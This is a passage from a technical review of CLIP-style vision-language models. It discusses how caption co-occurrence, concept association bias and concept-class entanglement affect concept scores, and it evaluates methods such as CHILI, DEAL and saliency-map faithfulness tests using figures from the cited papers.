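The main doubt is whether these results transfer to web data. MADMAN has a vocabulary of 33 tokens and at most two objects per scene, and the realistic settings come from 100 images in which the researchers admit it was sometimes unclear what counted as an object. The results are more credible because the trends were the same for combinations of digit and attribute kept out of training, such as a red 3, so the models hadn't just memorised each combination. The near-chance accuracy on realistic data also adds support, since it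 resembles what Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh measured for CLIP itself on swapped captions.

The experiment concerns binding between objects. Apart from the few held-out combinations, no digit has a typical colour. The captions also never mention an attribute that the digit lacks, as the captions that led to the hallucinated stripes in the invented example did. Recognition of the attributes stayed roughly stable on average while binding rose and fell, which supports treating the two as separate abilities.

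### Word co-occurrence in the training captions

Real training data does contain strong ties between things. One way to measure them is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the quantity behind the ideal score, applied to two words instead of an image and a caption:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where p(a, b) is the probability that a caption contains both words and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities for each word alone. Suppose that in a million captions "zebra" appears 1,000 times and "grass" 20,000 times. If the words were unrelated, about 20 captions would contain both. If 100 do, the PMI is ln 5, or about 1.6. If "laptop" appears 10,000 times but only once with "zebra", where chance predicts 10, the PMI is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies prevents a pair from looking weak merely because one of its words is rare.

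Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words in the captions of LAION-400M, the dataset used to train the CLIP models they tested. They kept the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times, then selected 200,000 pairs in which one word was an ImageNet class, such as "broom", and the other was something visible that accompanied it. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption containing both words, and an image generator made an image from the caption. Qu and Xie then tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet class.

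Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. CLIP gets each image either right or wrong, so with a 14-point gap, a correlation this high can only describe averages over groups of images. It shows that average accuracy rises very regularly with PMI, not that PMI predicts the result for a particular image. The largest model tested narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

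Another possible explanation is that the image generator, which was also trained on existing images, draws a broom badly when it has to put it somewhere unusual. Qu and Xie acknowledge this risk, and their second test largely avoids it by using real ImageNet photographs. They generated pictures of the accompanying objects separately, shrank them to at most a tenth of the photograph's size and pasted them in at random positions. The correlation fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. The photograph of the main object stayed the same whatever they pasted into it, so the pasted object must have influenced the score. It's less certain that co-occurrence is the reason, because objects that people often mention together also tend to be related in other ways. A pasted saddle, for example, may be good evidence for a horse.

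Fine-tuning on pasted images reduced the gap on new pasted images from 10 points to 1. But on the fully generated images, it changed the correlation only slightly more than fine-tuning on unedited photographs did. The model had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general.

Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA-1.5, an early large multimodal model that passes CLIP's image features to a language model, which answers questions. They trained a version using a LAION-400M CLIP and averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in each question and its answer. The score gap between high and low PMI was 15 points on TextVQA, which asks about text in images (correlation 0.70), 15 points on the open-ended questions of VQAv2, a general test (0.62), and 4 points on VQAv2's yes/no questions (0.80). The standard version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, had gaps of 10 points on TextVQA and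 13 on VQAv2's open-ended questions, even though the PMI values came from LAION.

These last results are correlational. Nobody edited the questions, and questions about familiar combinations may be easier for other reasons, including what the language model already knows. Qu and Xie also report that high PMI makes LLaVA more inclined to answer "yes" whatever the image shows. But their correlation of 0.77 covers only questions whose correct answer is "yes", so better recognition would also produce it.

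All of these classification tests show that CLIP's response to a class, such as "broom", depends on the other things in the picture. Concept-class entanglement is the reverse, where CLIP's response to an accompanying feature depends on the class, and these tests don't show that.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) come closer to a mechanism in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*. They analyse the gradients of CLIP's loss and conclude that frequent pairings strengthen the match between the image of a background and the name of the object that usually appears in it. A beach without a surfer would therefore still get some score for "surfer". They also found that, in photographs of people, the gap in CLIP's accuracy between women and men varied with the PMI between gender and the surrounding objects. By the same argument, frequent pairings would strengthen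 the match between the image of stripes and the word "zebra", though they apply the argument only to objects and their context.

### Combinations missing from the training data

CLIP can match captions to photographs even when it has never seen that combination of objects in training. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched two standard sets of photographs for images whose objects had each occurred in a model's training data, but never all in one example. When models had to find the right photograph for a caption, they did about as well on these images as on familiar combinations. Finding the right caption for a photograph was slightly harder. How often each object had occurred individually in the training data predicted success.

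Several details of the studies help reconcile the two findings. Wiedemer and colleagues note that a photograph with five objects counts as a new combination if no training example has all five, even when every pair is common. In retrieval, the caption can mention both objects, so both help to find the match, whereas in Qu and Xie's tests the correct answer names only the first object, so the second is a distraction. The main retrieval results also used a fairly lenient measure, counting a match anywhere in the top ten as a success. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only objects. They expect the result to extend to attributes in scenes with a single object, but are less confident about attributes in scenes with several.

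The evidence is less favourable for attributes in such scenes. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Peng, Uselis and colleagues built a synthetic test in which they knew exactly which attribute-object pairs a model had seen. They divided it into captions with only seen pairs, some unseen pairs and only unseen pairs. Accuracy fell from each group to the next for all nine CLIP backbones (the underlying pretrained networks). Because the researchers controlled which pairs were familiar, this is stronger evidence than a correlation on web data.

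They then examined a widely used benchmark, ARO VG-A, which asks a model to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Swapping tends to produce odd pairs. They compared the captions with those in COCO, a stand-in for the data used to train improved versions of CLIP. Attribute-object pairs in the correct captions overlapped with COCO's 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions. A model could therefore often pick the right caption without using the image, just by choosing the more familiar pairs.

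The percentages describe the benchmark and don't prove that models take the shortcut. Some evidence that they do is that the ranking of the models changed when the test was restricted to items where all the pairs were familiar or none were, so that models couldn't use familiarity to pick the answer. But only 1.2% of the items had no familiar pairs, so results for that group rest on few examples. The drop from seen to unseen pairs also appeared on two other benchmarks, with more noise.

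This study is about binding, but the shortcut is an association between an attribute and the kind of object that usually has it. High scores on swapped-caption tests may therefore partly reflect the same association that makes concept scores unreliable.

Wider variety in training appears to loosen such ties. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP-style models trained from scratch can bind attributes on new objects once they have seen enough combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), models trained on simple synthetic images handled new combinations better when the data had more colours or shapes, even if each colour or shape appeared in no more combinations than before.

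The training experiment closest to concept-class entanglement used drawing style as the shared feature. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), models were trained on sketches of some classes and tested on sketches of others. Accuracy was 28.1% when the classes sketched in training were also possible answers in the test, and 36.9% when those sketches were replaced with sketches of classes outside the test. The models had probably linked "sketch" with the classes sketched in training, and so predicted those classes too often for new sketches. This swap changed more than the overlap, but gradually reducing the number of overlapping classes also raised accuracy. The overlap was less harmful when the training data included sketches of more classes.

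## Score tests: whether a concept's score follows the concept or the class

The simplest test for concept-class entanglement is to compare a concept's score in pictures of one class that show the concept with its score in pictures of the same class that don't. If the score for "stripes" measures visible stripes, it should drop for zebras whose stripes are out of the frame.

### Hiding the concept and keeping the class

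Kazmierczak and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet, on CUB (photographs of 200 bird species) and on MonumAI (photographs of monuments in four architectural styles). Each triplet they picked consisted of two classes and a concept that belongs only to the first, such as tiger cat, gondola and "tail". For each triplet, they randomly sampled three groups of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. They averaged CLIP's score for the concept over each group. The table gives the results, apparently as cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

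| Dataset | Concept visible | Same class, concept hidden | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group without the concept outscored the group with it. A score that did not depend on whether the concept was visible would fail about half the time.

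The score follows the class more than the visible concept, because images with the concept hidden score almost as high as images that show it, while images of the other class score lower. On ImageNet, hiding the concept lowered the average score by 0.17, and switching to the other class lowered it by a further 4.36, about 25 times as much. On the bird photographs, hiding the concept slightly raised the score.

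These averages rest on only nine or ten triplets per dataset, and Kazmierczak and colleagues point out a confound in the comparison. A photograph that doesn't show a cat's tail is often a close-up of the cat, and close-ups tend to raise CLIP's scores. If hiding the tail lowers the score by as much as moving the camera closer raises it, the averages will match, and the table will understate CLIP's response to visible tails. The score would still be a poor measure of visibility, because a user who sees a high score can't tell which effect produced it.

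Editing a photograph avoids the problem, since the framing stays the same. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, made 452 pairs of photographs that differ in one essential part, such as a kettle with and without its spout. They tested three open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever a text names, but not CLIP's scores. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the part scores higher than a randomly chosen picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and no detector did better than 0.64.

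They also asked nine generative models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly for 94–100% of the original photographs, but reported that the part was missing in only 40–70% of the edited ones. Human annotators noticed the missing part in 98% of cases. So the tendency to report an expected part isn't just a side effect of close-ups, at least in these related systems.

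The detector result also casts doubt on the CUB row of the table. CUB doesn't mark where each feature is, so Kazmierczak and colleagues used Grounding DINO, one of the three detectors that Luo and colleagues tested, to decide which features were visible. It may have labeled some visible features as hidden and some missing ones as visible. Either mistake would bring the two averages closer together. The ImageNet row is stronger evidence because its part labels come from a separate dataset of outlined parts.

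### CHILI: keeping the part of the score that comes from the object

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), which tries to remove the misleading part of the score without retraining CLIP.

It starts by splitting the score into pieces. The CLIP image encoders they used are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, units that gather information from the patches. The final image vector is a sum of what each head took from each patch, plus a remainder, so the concept score is a sum too:

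S = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

Here A(i, l, h) is the contribution of patch i through head h in layer l, and ε is the remainder. For each head, the patches' contributions form a small heatmap.

CHILI then smooths each heatmap with a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the values around it. This removes isolated spikes, which vision transformers tend to produce at patches where they store information about the whole image.

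Next, each head gets a weight. This step needs a set of images in which the concepts have outlines. CHILI marks the patches where a head's heatmap is above its own average and measures how well they overlap with the outlined concept. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area:

w(l, h) = average of [1 − exp(−α · IoU)]

The constant α sets how quickly the weight rises with overlap. A head whose heatmap always misses the concept gets a weight of 0. CHILI then multiplies each smoothed heatmap by its head's weight and adds everything up to get the object share, which replaces the original score. It discards the rest of the original score as context.

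CHILI weights each head by its average behaviour, so it favours heads that usually point to the named part without checking whether they do so in the current image. This may be one reason the improvement is modest. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing images with the concept from images of the same class without it. Locate-then-correct is an earlier method that also looks for the heads responsible for hallucinations.

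| Score | ImageNet | CUB | MonumAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.550 |
| Locate-then-correct | 0.566 | 0.532 | 0.555 |
| CHILI | 0.596 | 0.533 | 0.587 |

The full score is no better than guessing on ImageNet and CUB. With CHILI, the image that shows the concept scores higher about 60% of the time on ImageNet and 53% on CUB, which is far too unreliable to tell whether a particular bird has a visible white belly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses the same measure to check the concepts inside whole bottleneck classifiers.

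CHILI's heatmaps are also slightly better at outlining things. On ImageNet, the average IoU with the true outline rose from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects and from 46.2% to 47.7% for individual concepts. (Other researchers fine-tune CLIP to get better heatmaps of parts, which CHILI avoids.)

A concept bottleneck model loses little accuracy when it uses the object share. Accuracy fell from 73.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet, from 74.7% to 74.3% on MonumAI and from 65.1% to 64.9% on CUB. Kazmierczak and colleagues take the small drop on CUB as a sign that the classifier was already using mostly the object. But the object share, with an AUC of 0.533, still contains little information about whether the named feature is visible. The classifier may be almost as accurate as before because the new scores still largely reveal the species.

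The paper acknowledges that the method ignores how earlier layers affect later ones and assumes that each head has only one function. The test images also still include the close-ups, which may cause some of the remaining errors.

### Concept association bias

An older test leaves the concept in view and adds a second object. This is the experiment with the lemon and the eggplant, in which CLIP tends to call the lemon purple. Yamada and colleagues named the effect concept association bias (CAB) and measured it with

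CAB = (other − own + 1) / 2

where "own" is how often the model gives the colour of the object in the question, and "other" is how often it gives the colour of the other object. A model that always gives the other object's colour scores 1, one that is always right scores 0, and one that picks between the two colours at random scores 0.5.

The comparison covered several models current in 2022 and 2023. BLIP and BLIP-2 can each answer by contrastive scoring, matching, or captioning. Contrastive scoring compares separate image and text vectors, as CLIP does, while matching processes the image and text together. Captioning is autoregressive, meaning that the model predicts a text word by word from the image and the preceding words. OFA works only this way.

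| Model | Own colour | Other object's colour | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1% | 93% | 0.961 |
| BLIP, contrastive | 9% | 88% | 0.896 |
| BLIP, matching | 12% | 84% | 0.859 |
| BLIP, captioning | 44% | 47% | 0.516 |
| BLIP-2, contrastive | 14% | 84% | 0.851 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 33% | 63% | 0.648 |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 36% | 56% | 0.599 |
| OFA | 86% | 8% | 0.111 |

(For CLIP, Yamada and colleagues also give a figure of about 80% for the other object's colour, in their first description of the test.)

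CLIP and OFA differ in training data and design as well as in training objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause. The comparisons within BLIP and BLIP-2 are more informative. In both, the bias is strongest when the model compares separate vectors and weakest when it generates a caption. This supports Yamada and colleagues' explanation that letting the image and text interact before the model answers reduces the bias.

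The control with unnatural colours links the effect to learned associations. In this control, CLIP gave the right object's colour 44% of the time and the other object's 52%, for a CAB of 0.54.

The association between an object and its colour also has limits. When Yamada and colleagues added the names of the fruits and vegetables to the possible answers, CLIP tended to choose an object's name over a colour, which suggests that "purple" stands in for "eggplant" mainly when "eggplant" isn't an option.

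A low CAB can be misleading, because a model can get one without answering correctly. Yamada and colleagues put a small transformer on top of CLIP and trained it to answer questions about images. On natural colours, the CAB fell to 0.371, but the model gave the right colour only 35% of the time and the other object's colour 9% of the time, so it usually named a colour that belonged to neither. On unnatural colours, it gave the right answer 22% of the time, half as often as the original CLIP. They suggest the training mostly taught the model which colours objects usually have. If so, the training reduced one kind of error by strengthening the tie between concept and class.

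### Retests on newer encoders

The bias persists in later models. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the colour test on OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger model from an open reimplementation of CLIP. With natural colours, the model gave the correct object's colour 11% of the time and the other object's 87%, for a CAB of 0.88. With unnatural colours, the figures were 62% and 36%. The original CLIP chose almost at random on these, so the newer encoder seems to have some ability to bind colours to objects, which natural associations override.

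The same encoder also made this mistake with other attributes. It assigned the right shape 38% of the time and the other object's shape 62% of the time. For temperature, the figures were 26% and 74%. The results for parts of objects are harder to interpret because the encoder was right only 36% of the time even with a single object.

Small differences in CAB scores between studies don't mean much. Fathi and colleagues tried twelve prompt wordings on another kind of model, a classifier built from an image generator, and its CAB ranged from 0.605 to 0.82. The wording closest to the original lemon study's gave 0.78, the second highest.

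*Auto-Comp* (2026) also tested colour binding in newer encoders. Models trained with the SigLIP objective, a variant of CLIP's loss, consistently did better than standard CLIP models, though some of the SigLIP models had different training data. Almost all the models did worse with realistic scenes than with white backgrounds, so tests with plain backgrounds may overstate how well models bind colours in ordinary photographs.

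Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors and could detect an object by its unique combination of colour and shape, while CLIP's own comparison with captions stayed at chance. At least some of the information about which colour goes with which shape is therefore in the image vector but is lost in the comparison with text, so better encoders may not be the only solution.

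### Whether CLIP knows concepts at all

The tests so far show that CLIP's scores are wrong in particular situations. In *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) asked more broadly whether the scores for a whole list of concepts measure the concepts they are named after.

They used the 312 attributes that CUB lists for birds, such as a needle-shaped bill. CLIP scored each photograph against every attribute, and the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the species from these scores. They trained a second classifier, the oracle, on the true attributes. To test whether CLIP's scores followed the attributes, they then gave the true attributes to the first classifier. If a high score for "red wings" meant that the bird had red wings, this classifier should have learned which species have red wings, and the true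 attributes should improve its predictions.

| Training input | Test input | Accuracy on 200 species |
|---|---|---|
| True attributes | True attributes | 98.0% |
| CLIP's scores | CLIP's scores | 52.6% |
| CLIP's scores | True attributes | 8.0% |

The classifier performed far worse when given accurate information. Yun and colleagues also found that only 37.6% of the attributes it weighted most heavily for each species were ones the species has, compared with 96.5% for the oracle. They concluded that CLIP's concept scores are useful for recognising birds but not interpretable.

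The 8% probably overstates the problem. The true attributes are zeros and ones, whereas CLIP's scores are continuous, so a classifier fitted to one may fail on the other even if the scores rank the attributes sensibly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same substitution raised the best accuracy on unseen combinations from 28% to 66% on MIT-States, a collection of photographs of objects in various states (such as "ripe apple"). The oracle's 98% isn't a realistic target either. Yun and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same list of attributes, so the oracle only had to learn which list belongs to which species.

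A smaller, more direct test had a similar result. *Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) had CLIP choose between one correct description of a bird's part and five wrong ones, for example "a bird with red wings" and the same phrase with other colours. CLIP was right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It did best on neck size, at 59%, and was at or below chance on the shape of the beak, the head and the wings. A language model supplied the correct descriptions for each species, so some may not fit the particular photograph, but this probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

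Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion about CLIP in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*. They argue that earlier tests erred in two opposite directions. Some prompts made CLIP look too good because they contained the class name. On CUB, accuracy was 63.5% when class names were paired with suitable descriptions, 62.1% with random ones, and 5.3% with descriptions alone. Other prompts made CLIP look too bad because they used experts' terms, such as "crested head pattern", or described traits that a photograph can't show, such as being nocturnal.

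Baron and colleagues' results support the point about wording. With species names removed, one of their CLIP models identified birds with 3.6% accuracy from short descriptions of single features and 19.8% from longer, free-form ones.

Zang and colleagues therefore used CLIP to help choose the concepts. They extracted objects from three million captioned images and asked a language model for visible features of each object. For each feature, they then compared CLIP's score across many images with the language model's judgement of whether the object in the caption has that feature. They kept the features with the highest mutual information between the score and the judgement.

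They applied Yun's test of swapping in the true concepts, and also asked people whether the concepts that contributed most to a correct classification described the image. On CUB, accuracy in the swap test was 3.6% with a random selection of the language model's suggestions and 44.6% with the new selection. The share of concepts that people judged correct rose from 24.2% to 67.3%. These figures seem to come from the selection alone, because the reported classification accuracy matches that of the version without further training.

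### How far the two findings conflict

Yun and colleagues tested a fixed list of concepts drawn up by bird experts and found that CLIP's scores don't measure those concepts as they should. Zang and colleagues found other concepts that the scores match much better. The two findings are compatible. Even with the selected concepts, the classifier was wrong more than half the time when given the concepts' true values.

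The true values also come from different sources. Yun's came from people who labelled the birds, and Zang's from a language model's output about which features a species has. Both are the same for every image of a species, so neither study can show whether a score responds to a visible feature or to the species that usually has it.

Zang's selection method may even favour entangled concepts. Suppose that CLIP gave every horse a low score for "striped" and every zebra a high one, even when the zebra's stripes weren't visible. Its scores would agree perfectly with a language model's description of zebras as striped, and "striped" would rank near the top. The human judgements are only a partial safeguard, because most photographs of zebras do show stripes. Kazmierczak's comparison within a class addresses this problem directly, so its results are more relevant to entanglement despite the small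 number of triplets.

The same concern applies to an optional step in which Zang and colleagues fine-tune the last layer of CLIP's encoders. CLIP first classifies each image, and training then adjusts the concept scores so that they predict that class when combined with the language model's table of typical features. For an image that CLIP labels as a zebra, this rewards a high score for "striped" even if no stripes are visible. They report that the step improves the quality of the concepts, but the improvement could come partly from tying the concept scores more closely to the class.

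CLIP still responds to visible features such as colour, but it uses colour partly as evidence of the class. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, recolouring photographs of fruit and vegetables reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming them from 81% to 51%. Its prediction for a yellow eggplant, for instance, shifted towards "lemon".

### Descriptions that CLIP prefers

In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write the descriptions that CLIP-style models score most highly, instead of testing concepts chosen by people. For each class, the language model answered 25 questions, such as how a photo of a lenten rose looks. Its reward was the average similarity between the description and real images of the class, minus a penalty for departing too far from its usual way of writing. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions into those with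 no information about the class ("Click to enlarge photo of..."), those that describe its appearance, and those that give only other facts, such as where a bird lives.

The experiment covered seven encoders and six datasets. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the new descriptions classified images more accurately than the standard set of 80 prompts. Descriptions with no information contributed substantially to the gain in 26 of these 33 cases. In 19 cases, informative descriptions helped on their own, and in 15 of those, facts that aren't visible contributed substantially.

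On a dataset of flower species, 45% of the descriptions CLIP preferred were uninformative, and 64% of the informative ones weren't about appearance. Accuracy was 63.3% with the standard prompts, 66.9% with the visual descriptions and 73.5% with the non-visual ones. For birds, accuracy was higher with the visual descriptions (53.4%) than with the non-visual ones (50.4%), so CLIP's preference varies between datasets.

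These descriptions normally include the name of the class, so the results show what helps when added to a name. They don't show that CLIP can identify a flower from "native to Europe" alone. The extra facts may help by clarifying the name. For example, a lenten rose isn't a true rose, and mentioning its genus, *Helleborus*, could move the text vector closer to the right flower. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues warn that this kind of training is unstable, and that ChatGPT's sorting agreed with their own only 86–88% of the time.

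Still, a phrase can evidently raise a class's score without describing anything in the picture, as one would expect from a model trained to match images with the text around them on the web. In a small follow-up, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added "Click to enlarge." to the standard prompt for a set of dog breeds. SigLIP's preferred descriptions often contained such phrases, and its accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.2%. CLIP's accuracy fell slightly, from 58.5% to 58.3%.

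## Saliency maps: where the model looks when asked for a concept

A concept score is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the image produced it. A foxhound's high score for "floppy ears" may come from the ears or from the dog as a whole. Saliency maps divide the score among regions of the image to estimate how much each one contributed.

### Computing a heatmap for a text

For convolutional encoders such as ResNet-50, the usual method is Grad-CAM. A convolutional layer turns the image into a grid of positions and gives each position a value for each of many channels, which respond to different visual patterns. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) lists the steps for CLIP. The researcher computes the score S between the image and a text, then the derivative of S with respect to every channel at every position. Averaging these derivatives over the P positions gives each channel a weight,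 and the heatmap M is the weighted sum of the channels:

α(c) = (1/P) Σ ∂S/∂A(p, c), summed over positions p

M(p) = max(0, Σ α(c) A(p, c)), summed over channels c

Here A(p, c) is the activation of channel c at position p. Suppose one channel responds to parallel bars. If increasing its activation would raise the score for "stripes", the channel gets a positive weight, and the map is bright wherever the channel is active.

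In a vision transformer, patches exchange information through attention, and an extra "class token" gathers what will become the image vector. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, trace this flow layer by layer. Each attention head has a table A of how much every token takes from every other token. They multiply each entry by its derivative, drop the negative results and average over the heads:

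Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∂S/∂A ⊙ A)

They then update a relevance matrix R at each layer:

R ← R + Ā R

R starts as the identity matrix because each token at first contains only its own information. Multiplying by R accounts for the mixing in earlier layers. After the last layer, the class token's row of R has one value for each patch, and these values form the heatmap.

In both methods, the text affects the map only through the derivatives. CLIP's image encoder never receives the text, so its activations and attention are the same for "floppy ears" as for "white chest". The score is the dot product of the text's unit vector and a vector that depends only on the image, so two texts with similar vectors have similar derivatives and similar maps, whatever the picture shows. Some of the overlap between concept maps may therefore come from the similarity of the texts' vectors.

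The maps are also coarse. ViT-B/32, a common CLIP encoder, cuts a 224-pixel-wide image into squares 32 pixels wide, so a heatmap has only 7 × 7 cells before software enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

### Different concepts, the same region

Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM for ResNet-50 and Chefer's method for ViT-B/32 to compare CLIP's heatmaps for several concepts of the same object. The concepts for a bald eagle included "white head", "yellow beak" and "long, broad wings". The heatmaps often highlighted nearly the same region for every concept, or highlighted the background. On an airliner, the heatmap for "high wingspan" was centred on the tail fin.

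They also kept the concept fixed and changed the animal, entering "tail", "eyes", "legs" (or "fins") and "body" for a bird, a fish, an insect, a mammal and a reptile. The maps for a given concept varied between species. Most covered the whole animal, and some fell on a watermark.

Concept-class entanglement would explain these maps, because if CLIP infers a tail from the kind of animal, it uses the whole animal as evidence for "tail". But a heatmap method that blurs its output would produce similar maps. Li and colleagues also chose these examples by hand and don't report how often a map falls on a watermark.

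### DEAL's two constraints

Their remedy, DEAL (short for "disentangle and localize"), fine-tunes CLIP to produce better-separated maps without needing anyone to outline the parts. For each class, GPT-3.5 lists visual features that overlap as little as possible. Let C₁ to C_K be these concepts, and g(text) the heatmap for a text. DEAL adds two terms to CLIP's contrastive loss:

R_disen = − Σ Dist(g(Cₖ), g(Cⱼ)), summed over all pairs with k ≠ j

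R_local = Dist((1/K) Σ g(Cₖ), g(class))

L = L_contr + λ R_disen + γ R_local

Dist measures how different two maps are, for example by summing the absolute differences between their pixels. Training lowers L, so the first term pushes the concept maps apart. The second term keeps their average close to the heatmap for the class name, which is meant to keep them on the object. For ViT-B/32, λ is 0.05 and γ is 0.01. With five concepts per class, one training pass through ImageNet took about eight hours instead of four.

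Neither term contains information about what a head or a tail looks like, so swapping the maps for "white head" and "yellow beak" would leave both terms unchanged. The correct assignment has to come from what CLIP has already learned or from the contrastive loss. The class heatmap also comes from the model, so if the map for "albatross" covers a watermark, the second term rewards concept maps that cover it too.

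### Overlap with real parts

The best evidence that DEAL works comes from part masks it didn't use in training. Li and colleagues compared the heatmaps with masks of 10 bird parts in 299 CUB photographs and of 40 parts in PartImageNet, a set of 24,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average overlap (intersection over union, in percent).

| Dataset and encoder | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | DEAL |
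|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ViT-B/32 | 10.49 | 10.24 | 15.69 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 6.31 | 6.52 | 12.04 |
| PartImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 8.79 | 7.25 | 12.73 |
| PartImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.92 | 5.19 | 10.04 |

DEAL improved the overlap in all four rows, while ordinary fine-tuning either barely changed it or made it worse, so DEAL's constraints are the likely cause of the improvement. Since the constraints don't specify which map belongs to which part, CLIP must already have encoded some information about the parts.

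The overlap is still low, partly because the maps are coarse. If a beak covers 200 pixels of a single 1,024-pixel cell, a map that highlights exactly that cell reaches only about 20% overlap. The heatmap method probably matters too. CHILI's head-weighted maps overlapped much more with ImageNet concepts, although the two papers may not calculate overlap the same way.

### What DEAL's own metrics measure

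Li and colleagues also propose two metrics that need no part outlines. "Disentanglability" is the distance between concept maps, rescaled from 0 to 1. For "localizability", an insertion test, they start from a blurred image, restore the pixels ranked highest in the heatmap, and measure how quickly the model's probability for the concept rises. These are the results for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet.

| Model | Disentanglability | Localizability | Accuracy |
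|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 0.361 | 0.633 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.323 | 0.618 | 68.9% |
| DEAL | 0.397 | 0.673 | 70.8% |
| DEAL without R_local | 0.702 | 0.623 | 62.7% |
| DEAL without R_disen | 0.354 | 0.657 | 60.4% |

R_disen trains the model to increase disentanglability, so measuring it on new images shows that the training generalised, but not that the maps are right. The score rises with any separation between maps, even if they are two small spots on the same ear. Without the class-heatmap term, disentanglability almost doubled, while accuracy fell below that of the original CLIP.

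Comparing the two encoders raises further doubts about the metric. On CUB, zero-shot ResNet-50 scores 0.679 and zero-shot ViT-B/32 scores 0.596, yet the ResNet's maps overlap less with the real parts. On ImageNet, the scores are 0.677 and 0.361, and the zero-shot ResNet scores far higher than even the ViT trained with DEAL. Because each encoder has its own heatmap method, these gaps may reflect differences between Grad-CAM and Chefer's method more than differences in how the encoders represent concepts.

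Localizability, too, is only an indirect test of location. It measures whether the map matches the model's behaviour, which is useful, but a map can pass without falling on the named concept. If CLIP's score for "long neck" depended on the giraffe's whole body, a map that highlighted the body would do well, because restoring those pixels would raise the score quickly.

R_disen also penalises correct overlap. For a tabby cat, GPT-3.5 lists both "striped fur pattern" and "dark 'M' on forehead", which should overlap because the striped fur includes the forehead.

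### Accuracy and spurious correlations

DEAL's 70.8% on ImageNet is 7.6 points above the zero-shot figure, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 5.7 of those points. Ordinary fine-tuning is the fairer baseline because both versions trained on texts that listed the concepts. The zero-shot figure also comes from earlier work, whereas DEAL classifies an image by averaging its scores for each class's concepts. Over five datasets, DEAL's average advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.1 points for ViT-B/32 and 2.1 for ResNet-50.

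Li and colleagues conclude that DEAL improves accuracy because it relies less on spurious correlations, such as the watermarks. They inferred this from the accuracy and the example heatmaps, without testing it separately. Accuracy on the five datasets can't confirm it, because each dataset's test images are much like its training images. If a watermark helps identify a class in both, a model that relies on it will be more accurate. A proper test would need images that break the correlation, for example by removing the watermark or moving it to another class.

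A small experiment in the supplement tests the link between concept and class more directly. Li and colleagues added five photographs of long-necked beakers to 5,000 COCO images and searched for "A photo of beaker with long neck." CLIP's top five results included two of the beakers, while DEAL's included all five. For five cars with stripes, CLIP found one and DEAL found all five. Li and colleagues concluded from CLIP's mistakes that it associates "long neck" with giraffes and "stripes" with zebras.

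These results are striking, but they come from two searches and ten added pictures. The comparison is also between DEAL and the original CLIP, and ordinary fine-tuning might have helped too, for example by improving the model's recognition of beakers, which are an ImageNet class.

### How faithful the heatmaps are

A heatmap is evidence about CLIP only if the highlighted regions affect CLIP's output. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by deleting pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with those that a map ranked highest, and by inserting pixels in the same order. If the map is faithful, classification accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. They measured faithfulness as the average accuracy during insertion minus the average during deletion. They also checked how often the brightest point of the map lay inside the object.

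| Heatmap method | Faithfulness | Brightest point inside the object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.134 | 12% |
| Grad-CAM | −0.074 | 18% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.025 | 47% |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.070 | 58% |
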